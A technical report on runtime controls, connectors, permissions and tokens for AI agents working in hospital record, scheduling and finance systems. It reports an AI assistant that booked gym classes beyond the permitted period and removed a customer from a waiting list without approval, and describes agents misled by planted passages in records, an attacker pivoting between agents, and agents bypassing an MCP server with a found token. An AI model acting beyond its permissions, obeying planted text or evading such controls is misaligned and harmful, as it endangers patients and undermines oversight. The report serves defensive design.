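# Runtime Controls and Connectors for AI Agents in Hospital Record, Scheduling and Finance Systems

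## Hospital systems, AI agents and the controls between them

Runtime controls are mechanisms that permit, limit, record or reverse what an AI agent does while it is running. In a hospital, they sit between a language model and the software that keeps patient charts, books appointments and bills for care. Most of that software is older than language models, and its builders expected people or fixed programs to use it.

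### The three kinds of system

The electronic health record, or EHR, is the hospital's main clinical system. It holds notes, laboratory results, medication lists and orders. Clinicians also use it to send drug orders to the pharmacy and test orders to the laboratory. Scheduling software books clinicians, rooms and equipment, and keeps the waiting lists. In finance, coders translate the care recorded in the chart into standard billing codes, billing software assembles the codes into a claim (a request for payment to an insurer), and other software matches incoming payments to claims. Finance also includes purchasing, which buys drugs and supplies.

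Each system depends on the others. A claim takes its date and clinician from the appointment and its diagnosis and treatment from the chart. When the pharmacy hands out a drug, purchasing has to replace it. The systems exchange much of this information as messages. According to HL7, which publishes the main standards for health data, an event in one system, such as an admission or a laboratory order, typically triggers a message, and the receiving system should then "do something" in response. One new entry can therefore start work in several departments before anyone looks at it again.

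The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers protected health information (PHI) in hospital record, scheduling and finance systems. The law firm Willkie summarises PHI as information that identifies a person, or reasonably could, and relates to that person's health, care or payment for care. An unpaid bill with a patient's name on it is therefore PHI, as is a blood test. The glossary definition from NIST, the US standards agency, excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer.

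### Agents and connectors

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools over several steps. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which presents 300 test tasks in a simulated hospital record, uses pneumonia to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can describe the standard treatment, whereas an agent could calculate the patient's risk scores, check allergies and earlier cultures, and queue the antibiotic orders for a physician to sign.

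The model only produces text. A program around it, the orchestrator, finds the tool calls in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model. The calls reach other systems through software called a connector. According to *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), another test environment for agents, clinical AI in production commonly uses an application interface of this kind and has no unrestricted access to the raw database tables. This limits what an agent can reach, though often not by much. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names overreach as the defining risk of a documentation agent, because EHR connectors typically grant broad access, while a summary of one patient's heart history needs only a small part of one chart.

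Connector designs often use three standards. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) represents health data as typed resources, such as Patient, Observation and Appointment. Programs send requests to a FHIR server to search for, read, create, update or delete these resources. As HL7 describes it, an update adds a new version and keeps the old ones, and a deletion marks the resource as closed without erasing it.

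SMART on FHIR is the set of rules by which an application gets limited permissions, called scopes, to use such a server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) comes from outside health care. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines it as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government explainer, describes MCP as a layer on top of FHIR, in which the agent sees a list of tools and each tool makes a FHIR request.

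### Reading, drafting and acting

How an agent can affect a hospital depends more on which of three kinds of operation it may perform than on how intelligent it is. Reading leaves the target system unchanged. Drafting proposes a change that takes effect only after a person approves it or it meets an approval rule. Acting changes the system directly.

| | EHR | Scheduling | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
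| Read | Fetch the latest potassium result | List next week's free clinic slots | Look up whether an insurer has paid a claim |
| Draft | Prepare a drug order for a physician to sign | Propose a slot for a clerk to confirm | Suggest billing codes for a coder to check |
| Act | File an order that the pharmacy will fill | Book the slot and notify the patient | Send the claim to the insurer |

An agent can disclose PHI even if it only reads records. Much of the everyday use consists of reading records and drafting text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reproduces prompts that clinicians typed into a record-search tool in live use. One clinician asked for a draft handoff from one attending physician to the next, and another had the tool fill in an uploaded questionnaire from the chart. A third prompt included the line "Only use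 notes written by physicians or APPs" (advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners). The model may or may not follow that instruction, whereas a runtime control would keep the other notes from reaching the model.

### The discharge agent

This invented case is the example used throughout. A patient is ready to go home after treatment for heart failure, and her physician asks an agent to prepare the discharge. The agent reads the morning's laboratory results and finds a potassium level of 3.1 millimoles per litre. This is low, and low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The agent drafts an order for replacement potassium, books a follow-up visit for the next week, and prepares the claim for the hospital stay.

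One task in *MedAgentBench* asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order a replacement. The hospital's administrators supply the codes for the test and the drug, along with a dosing rule of 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold, with a goal of 3.5. For this patient, whose level is 3.1, the dose is (3.5 − 3.1) ÷ 0.1 × 10, or 40 milliequivalents. The rule does not account for kidney function. If a patient's kidneys clear potassium poorly, an agent that follows the rule exactly can draft an order that could harm the patient and that a physician should refuse.

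The case also involves all three systems, with a different kind of operation in each. The potassium order is a draft, the appointment takes effect at once, and the claim stays inside the hospital until someone releases it.

### The path of one request

Before proposing the potassium order, the model reads the laboratory result, the medication list and some notes. Controls on reading determine which documents the agent can fetch at this stage, and they can remove or flag suspicious passages before they reach the model.

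The model then writes a tool call to create an order for 40 milliequivalents of this drug for this patient. The orchestrator receives the call before anything has left the agent's side, so this is the easiest place to stop it. A cap on the number of calls, or a person with a stop button, takes effect between calls.

The connector turns the call into a FHIR request to create a MedicationRequest, FHIR's form for a prescription, and attaches an access token that carries the agent's scopes. The connector itself limits the agent through its list of tools, so if the list has no tool for creating orders, the agent cannot make this call.

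The next step is the permission check. Under HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the current version of the SMART rules, the scope `patient/Observation.rs` allows an application to read and search one patient's observations, and a suffix can narrow it to laboratory results. The scope `user/Appointment.cruds` covers every appointment that the user can manage. Neither scope covers prescriptions, so if an agent with only these two tried to prescribe, it would get the web error "403 Forbidden". Scopes that a user grants never exceed that user's own permissions, so even with the right scope, an agent can't prescribe for a user who lacks that permission.

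A request that passes this check reaches the EHR, where other checks apply to the change itself. Software can test the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and usual dose range, and the EHR can then hold it unsigned until the physician approves it. The government explainer gives this arrangement, in which an agent proposes an order and a human signs it, as an example of how to constrain an MCP tool.

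Once the physician signs, the EHR stores the order, notifies the pharmacy and returns a reply. The orchestrator, the connector and the EHR can each write a log entry. The EHR's entry is the best evidence of what happened, because an agent's own account can be wrong. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks from real consultations, using a record server on which orders took effect. In a comparison of the two strongest models, most failures to act were cases in which the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. An agent can also submit an order and receive a false report of success. *MedAgentBench* does not forward an agent's orders to its record server; it only checks that they are readable, then reports success. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) submitted such orders to the server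 and found a destination that the server rejects, although *MedAgentBench* had reported success to the agent.

The last control is undoing an action. A FHIR server that keeps earlier versions of a record makes its text easy to restore. But cancelling a medication order achieves little once the patient has swallowed the tablets. The hospital then needs a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets the first, such as an urgent repeat blood test.

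### Why ordinary application security does not suffice

Hospitals already secure their applications by checking logins, restricting accounts, encrypting traffic and testing each release before it goes live. These controls work best when developers have decided in advance what a program will do with its access, but they have not done this for an agent.

The agent chooses its own sequence of tool calls. Tasks in *PhysicianBench* took 27 calls on average, but the number varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 16 on the same tasks. With 14 tools available, 27 calls allow roughly 10<sup>31</sup> different sequences, even ignoring the details of each call, so no reviewer can list them all in advance.

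An agent that passes a test once may also act differently on the next run. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents 50 tasks from *MedAgentBench* and ran each task five times with identical inputs. With an eight-billion-parameter model at a fairly high randomness setting, the set of orders varied across the five runs in all 43 tasks that led to any order, and in 28 of those the difference was in a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured. A smaller model at a low randomness setting diverged in only 3 of 20 tasks. Both models are small and compressed, and the researchers claim only that the effect exists, not that the rates apply to other models. Stronger models also vary, at least in whether they succeed. GPT-5.5, the best performer in *PhysicianBench*, completed 46% of tasks on a single try and 28% on all three of three tries. The two figures would be equal if its behaviour were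 perfectly repeatable, and the second would be about 10% if every task had an independent 46% chance of success on each try.

An agent may also complete a task in a way its user never meant to allow. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that used an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and remove another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal, and the user had approved neither action. An agent with access to a hospital's waiting list could similarly remove a patient.

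The text an agent reads can also change its behaviour. In older software, engineers can keep data and commands apart, so that a database never executes what a visitor types into a form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

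Hospital records are full of text from outside, including intake forms, patients' messages and uploaded letters. This text can mislead an agent without looking like an attack. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested groups of medical agents that review a case together and found that one planted passage could lead most of the agents to the same wrong answer. Defences that look for commands missed passages written as ordinary clinical remarks. In the discharge case, a false sentence about the patient's usual potassium dose might be enough to mislead the agent.

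Errors spread along the links between systems. If an agent misreads an old result as today's, the pharmacy prepares a drug that the patient does not need, and the wrong diagnosis enters the chart and the claim. The next agent to open the chart treats the diagnosis as correct. An attacker can use the same links. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a customer-service agent that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling component and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a companion scenario, every action in the log looks legitimate because it is recorded under a trusted agent's identity.

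The agencies want organisations to apply established security principles to agents, such as least privilege and continuous monitoring, and to add controls specific to AI. They do not conclude that agents need a separate security discipline. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A discharge agent with access to a patient's chart falls outside that advice, and some hospitals already use agents in ways that go against it.

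It is unclear how many health organisations use AI agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a security vendor's survey in which 28% of health organisations had agents in production, while *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) puts deployment at only 3% of health systems. The record vendors are pressing ahead with agents. Oracle Health has one for nurses that charts at the bedside (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*), and Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Hospital technology chiefs are more selective, and several name uses they still refuse in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026).

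## Connectors to record, scheduling and finance systems

The discharge agent needs connections to hospital systems to read a potassium result, book a visit and prepare a claim. Hospitals can make these connections in four ways. The agent can call a FHIR interface directly or through an MCP server. The EHR vendor can build the agent into its own product. The agent can also operate the screens by reading the display and sending clicks and keystrokes. The choice affects how much the agent can access and where the hospital can place controls.

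### Calling a FHIR interface directly

With a direct connection, the model composes the FHIR request and the orchestrator sends it. A request for the patient's latest potassium result looks like this:

`GET Observation?patient=123&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1`

In LOINC, the standard code list for laboratory tests, 2823-3 is the code for potassium in serum or plasma. The last two terms limit the response to the newest result.

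The agent can use only what the server offers. HL7 lets servers differ in which resource types and operations they support, but requires each server to publish a list of them. A developer can therefore check before deployment whether a hospital's server lets outside software create appointments. If it doesn't, the agent cannot book the visit this way.

The server checks every request against the agent's access token, whichever program sent it, so text that misleads the model can't widen the agent's access. But the agent can still send any request its permissions allow, and a token that lets it create one appointment usually lets it create hundreds. HL7's definition of the web interface leaves out authentication, authorisation and the collection of audit data, so their strength depends on the server a hospital has bought.

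This route often fails because hospitals record the same fact differently. One laboratory files potassium under the serum code, another under the code for whole blood, and a third under a code of its own. A search for the wrong code returns an empty list, just as it would for a patient who never had the test. Training helps, but the best system in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) answered only 77% of questions correctly, which the paper calls "well below the bar for autonomous clinical use".

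### Putting an MCP server in front

*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes each tool on an MCP server as a function with typed parameters. The developer defines these parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data, and the server can reject a call whose parameters don't match the schema. The server can also offer read-only material, such as a hospital's potassium protocol, separately from the tools that take actions.

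An MCP server can offer only what the underlying interface allows, and it can offer much less. The open-source framework that Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025) present in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* only reads and searches. They demonstrated it on synthetic patients from a public test server, which shows that the components work together but is little evidence of how they would handle a real hospital's records.

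Other servers give agents access to nearly every function of the system they connect to. The one described in pymedplum's *MCP Server* connects agents to Medplum, a health data platform. Once an administrator enables writing, its tools can create, update or delete FHIR resources of any type. Another tool, `raw_request`, gives access to any Medplum function that lacks a dedicated tool, including administrative functions. The documentation warns that anyone who reaches this server over an unprotected network has, in effect, "a Medplum admin shell".

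A short tool list restricts an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the FHIR server. Some agents can run code, and one that finds the access token in a configuration file can bypass the MCP server and call the FHIR interface directly. Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR* describes a product in which the MCP server translates and the FHIR server controls access. The FHIR server's limits therefore still apply if an agent bypasses the MCP server.

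### Agents inside the EHR product

EHR vendors also build agents into their own software. Epic, a major US vendor, has assistants called Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. It also sells Agent Factory. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* describes it as a platform for building, running and monitoring agents. According to MedCity News (2026), hospitals can use it to build agents that work across several parts of the EHR, and some tools go from concept to deployment in days or weeks.

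An agent of this kind can use internal functions that the vendor has never opened to outsiders, and it can work across departments without a separate connection. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that MEDITECH, another EHR vendor, has an agent that works out why an insurer refused a claim and drafts an appeal from the patient's chart. An outside developer would need access to both clinical and financial data to do the same.

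The vendor is well placed to enforce limits because it can run the agent's order through the same permission checks, drug warnings and logs as a physician's order, but a hospital can't easily confirm that it does. Epic told MedCity News that Agent Factory works within "existing guardrails and controls", which could mean extensive controls or very few. The hospital can't insert its own connector between the model and the record, so it has only the settings that the vendor provides. The agent also works only within the vendor's product, so a hospital with Epic's record and another company's scheduling software still needs a connection between them.

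### Operating the screens

A screen-operating agent uses a model to interpret a screenshot, choose where to click or what to type, and then check the result. Robotic process automation, an older technique, follows a fixed script through the same screens. Both can use any function available to their login, including functions with no programming interface, and both can operate insurers' websites. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests screen-operating agents on healthcare administration tasks.

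When an agent works through the EHR's screens, the EHR still applies the account's permissions and shows warnings about allergies or duplicate orders, which a direct interface might skip. But an agent can dismiss a warning as easily as a tired clinician can. The software around the agent receives only a click at a certain position on the screen, so it can't readily distinguish opening a chart from signing an order. The firmest limit available is a separate account for the agent, with a role that has no ordering screens.

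An agent that works through the screen can fail when the screen changes, such as when a redesigned form moves a button or an unexpected message covers it. Slow pages cause a worse problem, because an agent that clicks "Book", sees nothing happen and clicks again may make two appointments. An agent can also pick the wrong patient from a list of similar names. A tool tied to one patient would prevent that error.

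### The older formats behind scheduling and billing

Much of the traffic between hospital systems uses formats that predate FHIR. HL7 version 2 dates from the late 1980s. Each line of a message holds a group of related facts, and vertical bars separate the fields. The patient's potassium result might arrive from the laboratory like this:

`OBX|1|NM|2823-3^Potassium^LN||3.1|mmol/L|3.5-5.1|L|||F`

The line contains the test code, the value, the unit and the normal range, then an L for "low" and an F for "final". Scheduling systems send notice of new appointments in another type of version 2 message, and clinical departments send charges to billing in yet another. HIPAA's rules require hospitals to send electronic claims to US insurers in form 837 of X12, a family of formats for business documents. The insurer explains its payment in form 835.

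These formats are still in heavy use. Epic counts 592 billion transactions a year through "standards-based interfaces", which would include version 2 and X12, and 239 billion through its public web services. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, the US government explainer, lists version 2 among the formats that AI applications depend on.

The main difficulty for an agent is that an HL7 version 2 feed has no equivalent of a token limited to one patient. The feed is a standing connection between two systems, and the receiving system generally accepts what arrives. An agent that could write its own messages to the scheduling feed could cancel any patient's appointment. A safer connector gives the agent a tool for one task and builds the message itself from checked fields. The connector also has to confirm the result, because a version 2 acknowledgement may mean only that the message arrived.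 The surest check is to look up the appointment afterwards.

Hospitals usually send claims in batches through a clearinghouse, a company that checks them and forwards them to insurers. One reply concerns the format of the batch, another reports whether the insurer has accepted the claim for processing, and the payment decision can take weeks. If an agent mistakes the delay for a failure and resends the claim, the insurer receives a duplicate. Form 837 has a field that distinguishes an original claim (1) from a replacement (7) or a cancellation (8). The connector, rather than the model, should fill in that field from its own record of what it has sent.

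Stanford Health Care tried the older formats before it settled on FHIR. Its ChatEHR tool, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's chart, first drew on a reporting database that updated overnight, which was too slow for clinical decisions. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how the engineers then added live HL7 version 2 messages, found the two sources hard to reconcile, and moved to FHIR. Even with FHIR, making the data complete and timely took considerable engineering.

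Newer connections are slowly reaching scheduling and finance. In October 2026, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Epic introduced real-time booking with outside specialists, which had previously relied on faxes (Pennic, 2026, *VA-Epic Connection Enables Direct Specialist Scheduling for Veterans*). For finance, Epic is introducing an interface for requesting insurers' coverage requirements in real time, ahead of a US government deadline in 2027 (Pennic, 2026, *Epic Launches Coverage Requirements Discovery API*). This interface is used before a claim is submitted, and the claim itself still goes out in X12.

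### Tools and permissions to write

A careful design starts as read-only. pymedplum's server blocks all changes until an administrator sets `MEDPLUM_ENABLE_WRITES` to true, and it then prints a warning at start-up. This setting is crude because it lets an agent delete appointments as well as create them. The documentation tells administrators to pair it with an account with narrow permissions, which a hospital would have to set to allow bookings and forbid other changes.

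Test environments for medical agents use a more selective list of tools. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agents 18 tools, including nine that read the record and three that write to it. Every call has to name a patient, and most of the reading tools can restrict the search to a single hospital stay. *CliniCARE-Bench* adds a read-only database query tool, capped and logged separately, for questions that its clinical tools can't answer. A hospital could log such queries separately to find out which tools its agents lack.

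Writing calls for narrower tools than reading does. Fire Arrow contrasts `record_blood_pressure`, which takes a patient and two numbers, with `fhir_create`, which accepts an entire resource. The same contrast applies to the follow-up visit. A narrow tool for booking it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_followup_visit",
  "description": "Book one follow-up visit for the current patient.",
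  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "slot_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A slot returned by find_followup_slots"
      },
      "visit_type": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["heart_failure_followup", "blood_test_only"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["slot_id", "visit_type"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A general tool could do the same job:

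```json
{
  "name": "fhir_create",
  "description": "Create a FHIR resource of any type.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "resource_type": { "type": "string" },
      "resource": { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["resource_type", "resource"]
  }
}
```

The narrow tool has no field for the patient. The connector takes the patient from the session the physician opened, so the model can't book a visit for someone else, whether by mistake or by following instructions planted in a note. The connector can also reject any slot that its own search tool did not return. At worst, this tool can book the right patient into an unsuitable slot.

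With `fhir_create`, the model must write the whole appointment, including the patient, clinician, times and status. Some servers don't update the slot automatically, so the model may create a valid appointment but leave the slot marked as free, and a clerk can then give the same time to another patient. The tool would also accept a prescription or a claim, and only the token and the server's own rules would stop the model from creating one.

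Narrow tools take more work because someone has to write, test and maintain each one, and an agent gets stuck when it meets a task they don't cover. A hospital may accept broader tools for reading data, despite the extra disclosure. When the task involves writing data, it is usually better for the agent to get stuck than to have a broader tool, since a clerk can finish the booking by hand.

### Checking formats and codes

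The schema catches a missing slot or an unknown visit type. An order needs further checks before it leaves the connector. The dose must be a number, the unit must suit the drug, and the drug code must be on the pharmacy's list. An order for "40 mg" of potassium chloride is well formed, but 40 milligrams is only about half a milliequivalent, roughly a seventy-fifth of the dose the discharge agent calculated. A connector that accepts only milliequivalents for this drug would reject it.

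A connector can check codes against the hospital's own lists and return an error that the model can use. "Unknown drug code; search the formulary first" is more useful to an agent than "400 Bad Request", which may lead it to try codes at random. These checks establish that an order is readable and uses permitted values, but not that the patient should have the drug.

### Retries and conflicting changes

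Programs retry when the network fails, which can duplicate an order. Suppose the connector submits the order for 40 milliequivalents of potassium and the EHR stores it, but the reply gets lost. The connector can't distinguish this from an order that never arrived. If it sends the order again, the physician may find two orders, and a patient who receives both gets 80 milliequivalents.

An idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one action, prevents most duplicates caused by retries. The connector stores the key with the result of the first successful attempt. If another request arrives with the same key and contents, the connector returns the stored result and creates nothing. If the contents differ, the connector should stop and report a conflict. Fire Arrow requires an idempotency key on every tool that writes, and removes duplicates on the server.

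The orchestrator should derive the key from the task, such as "potassium replacement for this discharge", before the model writes anything. A model that writes its own keys may generate a new one when it tries again. A key computed from the contents of the order may also change, because a model may choose a slightly different dose on its second attempt, as Bellibatlu and colleagues saw when they repeated identical tasks.

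FHIR has a related feature, the conditional create. The request includes a search, and the server creates the new resource only if the search finds no match. For the potassium order, the header could be:

`If-None-Exist: identifier=discharge-8841-potassium`

Oracle's *Conditional Create* says the company's server runs the search first and creates nothing if it finds a match. But Firely, which makes another FHIR server, warns that a conditional create and a conditional update sent at the same time may both create a resource, even though one matches the other. A connector that handles one write at a time for each patient would not send both at once, though other software could still send a conflicting request at the same time.

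Conflicting updates need a different safeguard. Suppose the agent has booked the visit for Tuesday, and the physician asks it to add a note to the appointment. The agent reads version 3 of the appointment, but before it saves the note, a clerk moves the visit to Thursday, creating version 4. A FHIR update replaces the whole resource, so when the agent saves its copy with the note added, the visit goes back to Tuesday and the patient comes on the wrong day.

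To prevent this, the connector sends the version it read in the header `If-Match: W/"3"`. The server compares that number with the current version and rejects the update if they differ. After a rejection, the connector fetches version 4 and lets the agent add its note to that version.

Servers differ in how strictly they apply the check and how they report a conflict. HAPI FHIR's *REST Operations* gives 409 as the error code for a mismatch, while Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services* gives 412. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, which covers a national system in England, requires the header on every update and uses 409 for a mismatch and 412 for a missing header. A connector written for one server may therefore misread an error from another. It should never respond to an error by resending the update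 without the header, since many servers would accept that and overwrite the clerk's change.

*Analyzing Healthcare Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that such collisions are likely because EHRs, pharmacy systems, laboratory systems and medical devices can all write to the same resources with no protocol to coordinate them. The paper overstates the problem by saying that FHIR's conformance guidelines never mention the version header, since HAPI FHIR traces the mechanism to an early release of the standard. Its complaint is still fair, because FHIR makes the header optional and a client can omit it.

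Version checks also cover only the resource the agent is updating. The potassium order is a new resource, so it has no earlier version to compare. If a repeat blood test comes back at 4.2 while the agent is drafting the order, the server will still accept the order. The connector has to fetch the latest potassium result just before it submits the order, and stop if the value has changed.

### Limits on the number of calls

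A rate limit caps how many requests an agent can send in a given time. It protects the EHR from an agent stuck in a loop and slows one that has started to copy charts. Fire Arrow applies limits to each agent and to each person on whose behalf the agent works, so that one physician's faulty task doesn't use up everyone's allowance.

The right cap on calls is hard to choose. Tasks in tests by Liu and colleagues averaged just under 30 calls, so a cap of 30 would have interrupted much legitimate work. Limits on writes can be far tighter. A discharge needs one follow-up booking, so the connector can reject a second regardless of why the agent requested it.

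### What current products expose

Several products now connect language models to Epic's record, and most of their documented access is read-only. OpenAI's plugin, announced on 1 September 2026, lets ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex fetch notes, medications, diagnoses, hospital encounters and laboratory results through FHIR. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin can't update records, place orders, message patients or override the restrictions on a chart. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account and sees only what that account permits, and the plugin's settings can't grant access that Epic withholds. Administrators must test the connection on synthetic records before they set it up for live ones.

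With this plugin, the discharge agent could find the potassium level of 3.1 and suggest an order as text. The physician would have to enter the order in Epic, and staff would have to book the visit and prepare the claim. This removes the risk of a duplicate or misdirected write, but an incorrect summary can still lead a physician to the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians gave 4,363 safety ratings to responses based on connected records, of which 99.1% were favourable and about 39 were not.

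ChatEHR, which Stanford's hospital developed in-house, has been in use since the summer of 2025. It runs inside Epic and inherits the identity of the clinician and of the patient whose chart is open. Users can limit a session to certain dates and types of record. A server offers functions for specific tasks, a data service fetches data through FHIR, and an integration service handles logins, rate limits and logging. Every request to a language model passes through one gateway that Stanford runs itself. Stanford HAI describes read access to the record and some automated workflows, but no tool for placing orders or booking visits. The data service keeps copies of frequently requested information to save time, which needs care in any design of this kind because a copied potassium result, for example, could be out of date.

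Epic's Connectors let Epic's agents, and the agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory, look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. They don't give outside agents access to Epic. Landi (2026) reported the launch on 21 October in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Epic (2026) describes what Connectors "will" do and plans some of the pieces for 2027, so the launch does not prove wide use. Connectors move part of the enforcement out of the EHR, because the other application has to control what the agent may do there. Patient data may also leave Epic with the request.

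Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its systems through incoming MCP connections. At HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas, Epic's Antonia Papajani said on 18 November 2026 that the company would build these at the same time as outgoing connections, which it had already planned for 2027. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that developers should be able to distribute ready-made outgoing connectors through Epic's app marketplace from March. Papajani gave no month for incoming connections and did not say which clinical or administrative functions they would expose, so hospitals can't yet know whether an outside agent will be able to book visits or only read existing bookings.

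### The exchange at HLTH

In the same session, Brendan Keeler, who leads interoperability work at HTD Health, said that "MCP is just an API," meaning that it can reach only what the EHR makes available. He added that software operating the EHR's screens can sometimes reach more of a workflow, which gives developers a reason to use it when the API lacks a function. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software that navigates screens on a virtual machine. He accepted that screen automation has its uses, but preferred a direct connection wherever one exists.

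Howard's and Keeler's views are largely compatible. A direct connection is the better choice for reading a potassium result, but it doesn't help with a task that the interface doesn't support. In effect, they disagree about how often such tasks arise, and neither gave a count.

Keeler's point implies that a vendor can weaken security by leaving order creation out of its interface. No outside agent can then order a drug through the interface, but a developer who needs the function can have the agent use the ordering screens with a clinician's login. The agent may be able to order anything that the clinician can, and the hospital loses its narrow tools, idempotency keys and version headers. A well-designed tool for draft orders would be safer than no tool if the agent would otherwise use the screens.

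The table sets out where each control can sit on each route.

| Control | Direct FHIR | MCP server over FHIR | Vendor's built-in agent | Screen operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Read-only token | No write tools, plus a read-only token | Vendor's settings | Account with no right to edit |
| One permitted action, such as booking a visit | Difficult, since permissions mostly follow resource types | Narrow tool | Vendor's design of the agent | Role with few screens |
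| Format and code checks | FHIR server | Connector, then FHIR server | Inside the product | The form's own checks |
| Protection against duplicates | Conditional create, where the server supports it | Key that the connector stores | Inside the product | Agent has to look for an existing entry |
| Detection of conflicting changes | Version header, if the client sends it | Version header that the connector always adds | Inside the product | The EHR's own locks and warnings |
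| Limit on calls | FHIR server | Connector and FHIR server | Vendor's settings | Orchestrator |

An MCP server gives the hospital the most places to add its own controls, if the agent can't bypass the server. A built-in agent may have equally good controls, but the hospital has to take more of them on trust.

The session also covered who decides which applications may connect. The news outlet STAT had reported complaints from developers and hospital customers who struggled to get access or help from Epic. Howard answered that patients and health systems choose the applications: "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application." Papajani said that developers can use the company's open.epic site without its approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to address without details. Keeler acknowledged that Epic's support programme had improved, but said some developers still worry about the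 intellectual property terms in its agreement. If Howard is right, the hospital is also responsible for inspecting each connector, including its list of tools, how it handles retries and the account it uses.

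## Agent identity and permissions

The account behind a connector sets the outer limit on what an agent can do. Before the discharge agent can read the potassium result, its software has to prove its identity and obtain an access token to send with every request. SMART on FHIR and MCP both base this on OAuth, a web standard for giving one program limited access to another.

### Registering the agent

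The application registers with the EHR once, before the agent does any work. Under HL7's *App Launch*, it supplies the web addresses that may receive its authorisation replies, and the EHR assigns it a client ID. An application that runs on a secure server can also register a public key, and its developer keeps the matching private key secret.

Under HL7's *Client Authentication*, the application writes a short statement for each token request and signs it with its private key. The statement contains the application's client ID, the authorisation server's address, a value the application will never reuse and an expiry time at most five minutes away. The server checks the signature against the public key and rejects any statement that repeats an earlier value, so a thief who copies a used statement can't use it again.

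The signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the key. A hospital cannot tell from it which language model is running, what the model's instructions are, or whether the developer changed either last week. A hospital that wants to approve the model and its instructions needs a contract that requires the developer to notify it of changes.

MCP clients often connect to servers that their developers have never dealt with, so the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) does not require clients to register in advance. A client can instead publish a document about itself at a web address or register automatically, though automatic registration remains only for older systems. A hospital knows which agents it uses, so it can insist on advance registration. It should also check that the MCP server requires a token, because authorisation is optional in MCP.

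### Obtaining a token

An agent that works alongside a clinician usually gets access when the clinician launches it from a patient's chart. When a physician launches a discharge agent, for example, the EHR passes the agent's software a code for the current session, and the software replies with the scopes it is requesting. The EHR applies the hospital's policy, may ask the physician for approval, and returns an authorisation code that usually expires within about a minute. The software exchanges this code for an access token.

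The reply also contains the patient's identifier and the scopes that the EHR granted. These can differ from the scopes the software requested, so the connector should compare the two before the agent starts. Any scope that begins with `patient/` applies only to that patient. If the physician opens another chart, the EHR doesn't automatically notify the agent, which continues to work on the first patient. The agent's window should show the patient's name, or the physician may read one patient's potassium level while looking at another's record.

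HL7's *Backend Services* covers software that runs without a user, such as a service that monitors incoming laboratory results and raises alerts. The hospital decides at registration which data the software may use. The software then sends its signed statement and receives a token in a single exchange. Its scopes normally begin with `system/`, so `system/Observation.rs` covers the observations of every patient whose data the hospital has cleared the software to use.

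### Expiry and revocation

HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour for an app launch and five minutes for a backend service. An agent launched by a physician can continue beyond the hour with a refresh token, a second secret that it exchanges for new access tokens. With the scope `online_access`, the refresh token works while the physician remains online. With `offline_access`, it works for as long as the server and the user allow. An agent handling a discharge doesn't need offline access because the task takes only minutes.

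When a connector refreshes an access token, it can request fewer permissions but can't add any, so it can give each step its own token. While the agent reads notes and uploaded letters, which may contain planted instructions, its token can allow only reading. The connector can then fetch a separate token for drafting the order.

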